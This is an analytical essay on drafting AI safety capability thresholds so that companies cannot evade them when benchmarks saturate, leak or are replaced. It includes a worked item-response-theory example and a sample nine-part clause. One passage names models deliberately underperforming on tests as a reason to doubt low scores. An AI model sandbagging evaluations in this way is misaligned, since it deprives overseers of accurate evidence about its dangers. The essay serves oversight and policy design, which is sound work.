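Jackson and colleagues say a good threshold is "clear, evidence-based, and operationalizable". They want it to be quantitative even where the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching it. They would combine benchmarks, red teaming and other evidence in a Bayesian network, which is a network of linked probabilities. If a test saturated, a company using one would still have an estimate, though a less precise one.

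In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic still favours written arguments over tests specified in advance. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

These positions are largely compatible. Jackson and colleagues want precise thresholds, while Anthropic wants freedom to choose the tests. A company can have both if it decides in advance what happens when a test fails. The design below combines published advice with inferences from the two precedents.

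| Part of the clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ability described in words | Jackson and colleagues, and the company thresholds they collected |
| Fixed version, harness and effort | Inference from the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores |
| A number that marks a test as spent | Inference from LIBOR |
| Safeguards by default | Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra |
| Matching the old trigger on a new test | Inference from car emissions and item-response theory |
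| An outside decider | Stelling and colleagues on oversight, and Anthropic's criteria for reviewers; giving reviewers a binding decision is an inference |
| Public record and limits on weakening | Stelling and colleagues on change logs; the notice period is an inference |

### Describing the ability and fixing the test

A threshold can be precise without naming a benchmark. Among the examples Jackson and colleagues collected, Meta's threshold concerns finding flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Magic's includes cutting a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws by at least a factor of ten. A test designer could write a new test for either. Microsoft's threshold of "meaningful uplift" to a low- or medium-skilled attacker is much less specific, so it would be harder to test.

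The description also needs a fixed point of comparison. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns help beyond what other public tools provide, and those tools improve every year. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a fifth, no single model adds much, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.5. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for novel weapons by measuring a model's help relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

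The test then serves as evidence, and the company has to specify how it will run the test. ISDA's contracts follow an interest rate even when its administrator changes how it is calculated. That is sensible for a regulated rate, but a benchmark's makers may remove the easy tasks and keep the name, so the clause should specify which version of the benchmark it means.

The harness is harder to specify in advance because attackers will use better ones as they appear, so a rule for choosing a harness works better than naming one. Under this rule, the company counts the highest score from any harness that it sells or that its testers can build in a set time. It can state effort as a number of attempts and a budget in dollars. Because a dollar buys more computing each year for both testers and attackers, a fixed budget partly keeps up with what attackers can do.

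### When a test is spent

A saturated benchmark can still trigger safeguards. If a commitment requires them at a score of 50%, a model that scores 99% should get them. But the company can no longer use the test to show that a model is below any higher danger level, and it has a legitimate reason to stop running the test.

A clause should therefore define saturation with a number, so that the company can't choose a convenient time to declare it. One reasonable threshold is when a model from any developer reaches 90% of the highest legitimate score. On SWE-bench Verified, where about 84% of the tasks are sound, that would be about 76%. Counting other developers' models gives slower companies some warning. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index would be a poor sign here because it is also high when all the leading models do equally badly.

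Building a harder test takes time, so a company has to start before the current one is saturated. It can calculate when to start the same way it calculates an alert threshold. If the best score rises by 5 points a month and a new test takes six months to build, the company should start when a model reaches 60% so that the new test is ready by the time scores reach 90%.

A test can also become invalid, for instance because its answers have leaked. A leak can show up as a higher score on old tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty. If a model scores about 50% overall on 200 old tasks and 100 new ones, a gap of at least 15 points would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. A test is also invalid if low scores are no longer believable, such as when models underperform deliberately. No simple statistic can show whether low scores are believable, so someone has to make a judgement, as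 the regulator did for LIBOR.

The company should apply the safeguards unless a valid test shows that the model is below the threshold. If it finds fault with its test, it then remains bound until it has a better one. If the safeguards applied only when a test showed that the model had crossed the threshold, the company might escape the obligation by criticising the test.

### Replacing a test without raising the threshold

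Suppose benchmark B consists of 200 practice networks for a model to break into, and a company adds safeguards when a model scores 50%. Benchmark C has 200 much harder networks. An older model, Hazel, scored 75% on B and 2.5% on C.

The S-curve used for item-response theory shows what the old trigger is worth on C. With a = 1, a model's distance above a test's difficulty is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), where P is its score:

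Hazel on B: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

Hazel on C: ln(0.025 / 0.975) ≈ −3.66

C is therefore about 4.76 units harder than B. A model exactly at the old trigger would score

1 / (1 + e^4.76) ≈ 0.85%

on C, or about two networks out of 200. If the company adopts C and keeps its 50% trigger, the effect is the same as raising the trigger on B from 50% to about 99%. It has greatly weakened its promise without changing the number.

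The simple ratio that the EU used for cars would give 1.7% here, twice the right figure, because scores don't rise in proportion to ability. Inflating the baseline would cause a larger error. If the company gave Hazel an especially good harness for C and raised its score to 10%, the calculated trigger would rise to about 3.6%, more than four times the right figure.

Even the correct trigger of 0.85% is hard to use, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail on all 200 networks about 18% of the time. C is too hard to measure this level of ability. B still measures it well, even though the best models have saturated it. The company should therefore keep B for the threshold it was designed for and use C for a higher one. If B becomes invalid, the best replacement is a set of new tasks about as hard as B's.

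When a company must change tests, it should run both the old and new tests on several models, including at least one that scores between 10% and 90% on each. Every run should use the same harness and effort, and an outside reviewer should repeat the baseline runs. Until the company has tested at least two new models on both tests, reaching the trigger on either one should require the safeguards. Companies should also keep their old models, since running them on a new test provides some of the history that lenders already had for LIBOR and SOFR.

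If experience shows that models that score 50% on B are harmless, the company may have good reason to raise the threshold. But it should propose the higher threshold openly, with evidence, and not let the threshold rise through a change of test.

### Who decides and who can check

Under ISDA's terms, neither the payer nor the receiver decides that LIBOR has lost its meaning. AI companies usually make the equivalent decision themselves, and Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

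At Anthropic, executives still make the final decision, and outside reviewers only comment. Anthropic sensibly requires reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for revenue.

A durable clause would let a reviewer decide only whether a test is still valid and what trigger on a new test is equivalent to the old one. If the reviewer couldn't reach a decision, the safeguards would apply. The company would still decide whether to release a model with those safeguards in place. Companies are more likely to accept this than a general veto, and it covers the decisions that the team shipping the model has the strongest incentive to get wrong.

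The clause should also require the company to publish each score, how it ran the test, and whether the model met the condition, even for a model it never releases. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a promise like Magic's has taken effect.

A threshold is most at risk of being loosened when a model is close to it. In its policy, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" weakening its safety goals simply because it can't achieve them. That is the right principle, but it covers the company's roadmap of safety work, not its capability thresholds. A firmer rule would require six months' public notice before the company loosened a threshold, and would bar it from applying the looser threshold to any model whose training had already begun. The rule would still let the company tighten a threshold immediately.

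### A one-line clause and its replacement

Suppose the company's original clause was:

*If a model scores 50% on benchmark B, we add safeguard S.*

Here S means that the company lets only vetted security professionals get help with attacks and monitors every use of the model as an agent. The company's newest model, Rowan, scores 99% on B with the harness the company sells and 46% with a basic one. It scores 45% on C.

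The company could avoid adding S to Rowan by using the 46% score, since the clause doesn't mention a harness, or by declaring B saturated and switching to C, where Rowan scores below 50%. It could also add S to Rowan and then retire B, so that its next model never has a score that could trigger the clause. None of these requires evidence that its models have become less dangerous.

A full replacement might read as follows. The amounts are illustrative.

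1. *Threshold.* A model is above this threshold if five people with undergraduate training in computer security and $100,000 could use it to break into well-defended company networks, and could not have done so with the best AI models of 2023.
2. *Safeguards.* The company will put S in place before it releases a model above the threshold or lets staff use it outside a sealed test environment. S counts as in place only if outside testers fail to find a reliable way around it in 500 hours.
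3. *Evidence.* The company will run version 1.0 of B on a form of the model that does not refuse, with five attempts per network and $200 of computing per attempt. It will use the best harness that it sells or that its testers can build in four weeks. The highest score counts, and a score of 50% or more places the model above the threshold.
4. *Saturation.* B is saturated once any developer's model reaches 90% of the highest legitimate score. The company will keep using B for this threshold, but not to argue that a model is below a higher one. If it has no other valid test for the higher threshold, it will apply that threshold's safeguards.
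5. *Invalidity.* B is invalid if its makers withdraw it and the company can no longer run it, if a model's score on 100 new networks of equal difficulty is at least 15 points lower, or if the reviewer finds that low scores are unreliable.
6. *Default.* The company will treat a model as above the threshold unless a valid test shows that it is below. Retiring a test does not remove S from any model.
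7. *Succession.* A replacement for B must be of similar difficulty. The company will run both tests, with the same settings, on at least three older models and the next two new ones. Until it has done so, reaching either trigger is enough to require S.
8. *Decider.* An outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company will decide whether a test is valid and will set the matching trigger. The team releasing the model has no vote.
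9. *Record and changes.* The company will publish every result and its settings within 30 days. Any loosening of this clause, including this paragraph, takes effect after six months' public notice and never applies to a model already in training.

The two versions treat Rowan very differently.

| What happens | One-line clause | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan scores 99% with one harness and 46% with another | The company can choose 46% and leave out S | The 99% counts, so S applies |
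| The company suspects that answers leaked | It can disregard the score | S applies while the reviewer oversees a test on new networks |
| The company adopts C, on which Rowan scores 45% | Rowan is below 50%, so S does not apply | B still decides whether S applies |
| The company retires B before its next model | That model has no score, so S does not apply | S applies by default |
| The company wants a higher trigger | It can raise the trigger immediately | It must give notice, and Rowan keeps S |

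If the suspected leak was real and Rowan scores 30% on the new networks, the reviewer can accept this as valid evidence and the company can release the model without S, having lost only the time the extra test took. If Rowan scores 60%, the leak inflated its original result but did not change the decision.

Rowan's 99% also means that B can't show whether the model is below the company's next threshold, which covers attacks on hardened systems. C may be able to, if the reviewer has set a trigger for that threshold. Otherwise the company applies the stronger safeguards until it has a suitable test.

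### Precision, flexibility and cost

Precise rules go out of date. Four weeks to build a harness may prove far too long if models learn to build their own, and 500 hours may be too little to test S against automated attackers. A commitment should therefore be precise mainly about things that change slowly, such as who decides, what happens by default and how much notice the company must give. The choice of test can then change without affecting the obligation. The remaining numbers will need revision, but the company can make them stricter immediately.

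A company can use a flexible rule to excuse almost any decision. Anthropic's case-by-case safety arguments can include evidence that no fixed test would cover, but their reliability depends largely on who judges them. This flexibility is safer when safeguards apply by default, as they did in Anthropic's 2024 policy.

Strict defaults could hold up harmless models. Whether that is worth the cost depends on the safeguard. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would cause if it were, e the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, and c the safeguard's cost. Applying it is worthwhile if

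p > c / (e × H)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm. Monitoring that costs $50 million and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%. A pause that costs $2 billion and prevents all of it is worthwhile only above 20%. For an untested model, the chance might easily fall between the two. Monitoring and restricted access should therefore apply automatically when tests fail, while a long pause should need more evidence. Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding protections.

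This also makes the clause more likely to survive. If a failed test always meant a pause, the company would have a strong incentive to rewrite its policy. The replacement clause still bars the company from releasing Rowan until S works, but that is easier to defend than a general pause because the company can end the delay by fixing the safeguard.

The hardest objection to answer is that no wording can bind a company that is free to rewrite its policy. Courts could enforce LIBOR contracts, and carmakers couldn't change the EU's regulation. Anthropic requires its board to approve policy changes in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker threshold until that day.

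A notice period helps, but a company could delete that too, so it would have more force if someone outside the company could enforce it. A large customer or investor could write the clause into a contract, much as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI required both companies to consent to changes. Where the law requires a company to follow its published framework, as in California, skipping the promised notice would probably break the law. The company could still weaken its threshold after six months, but regulators and the public would have had that time to object.
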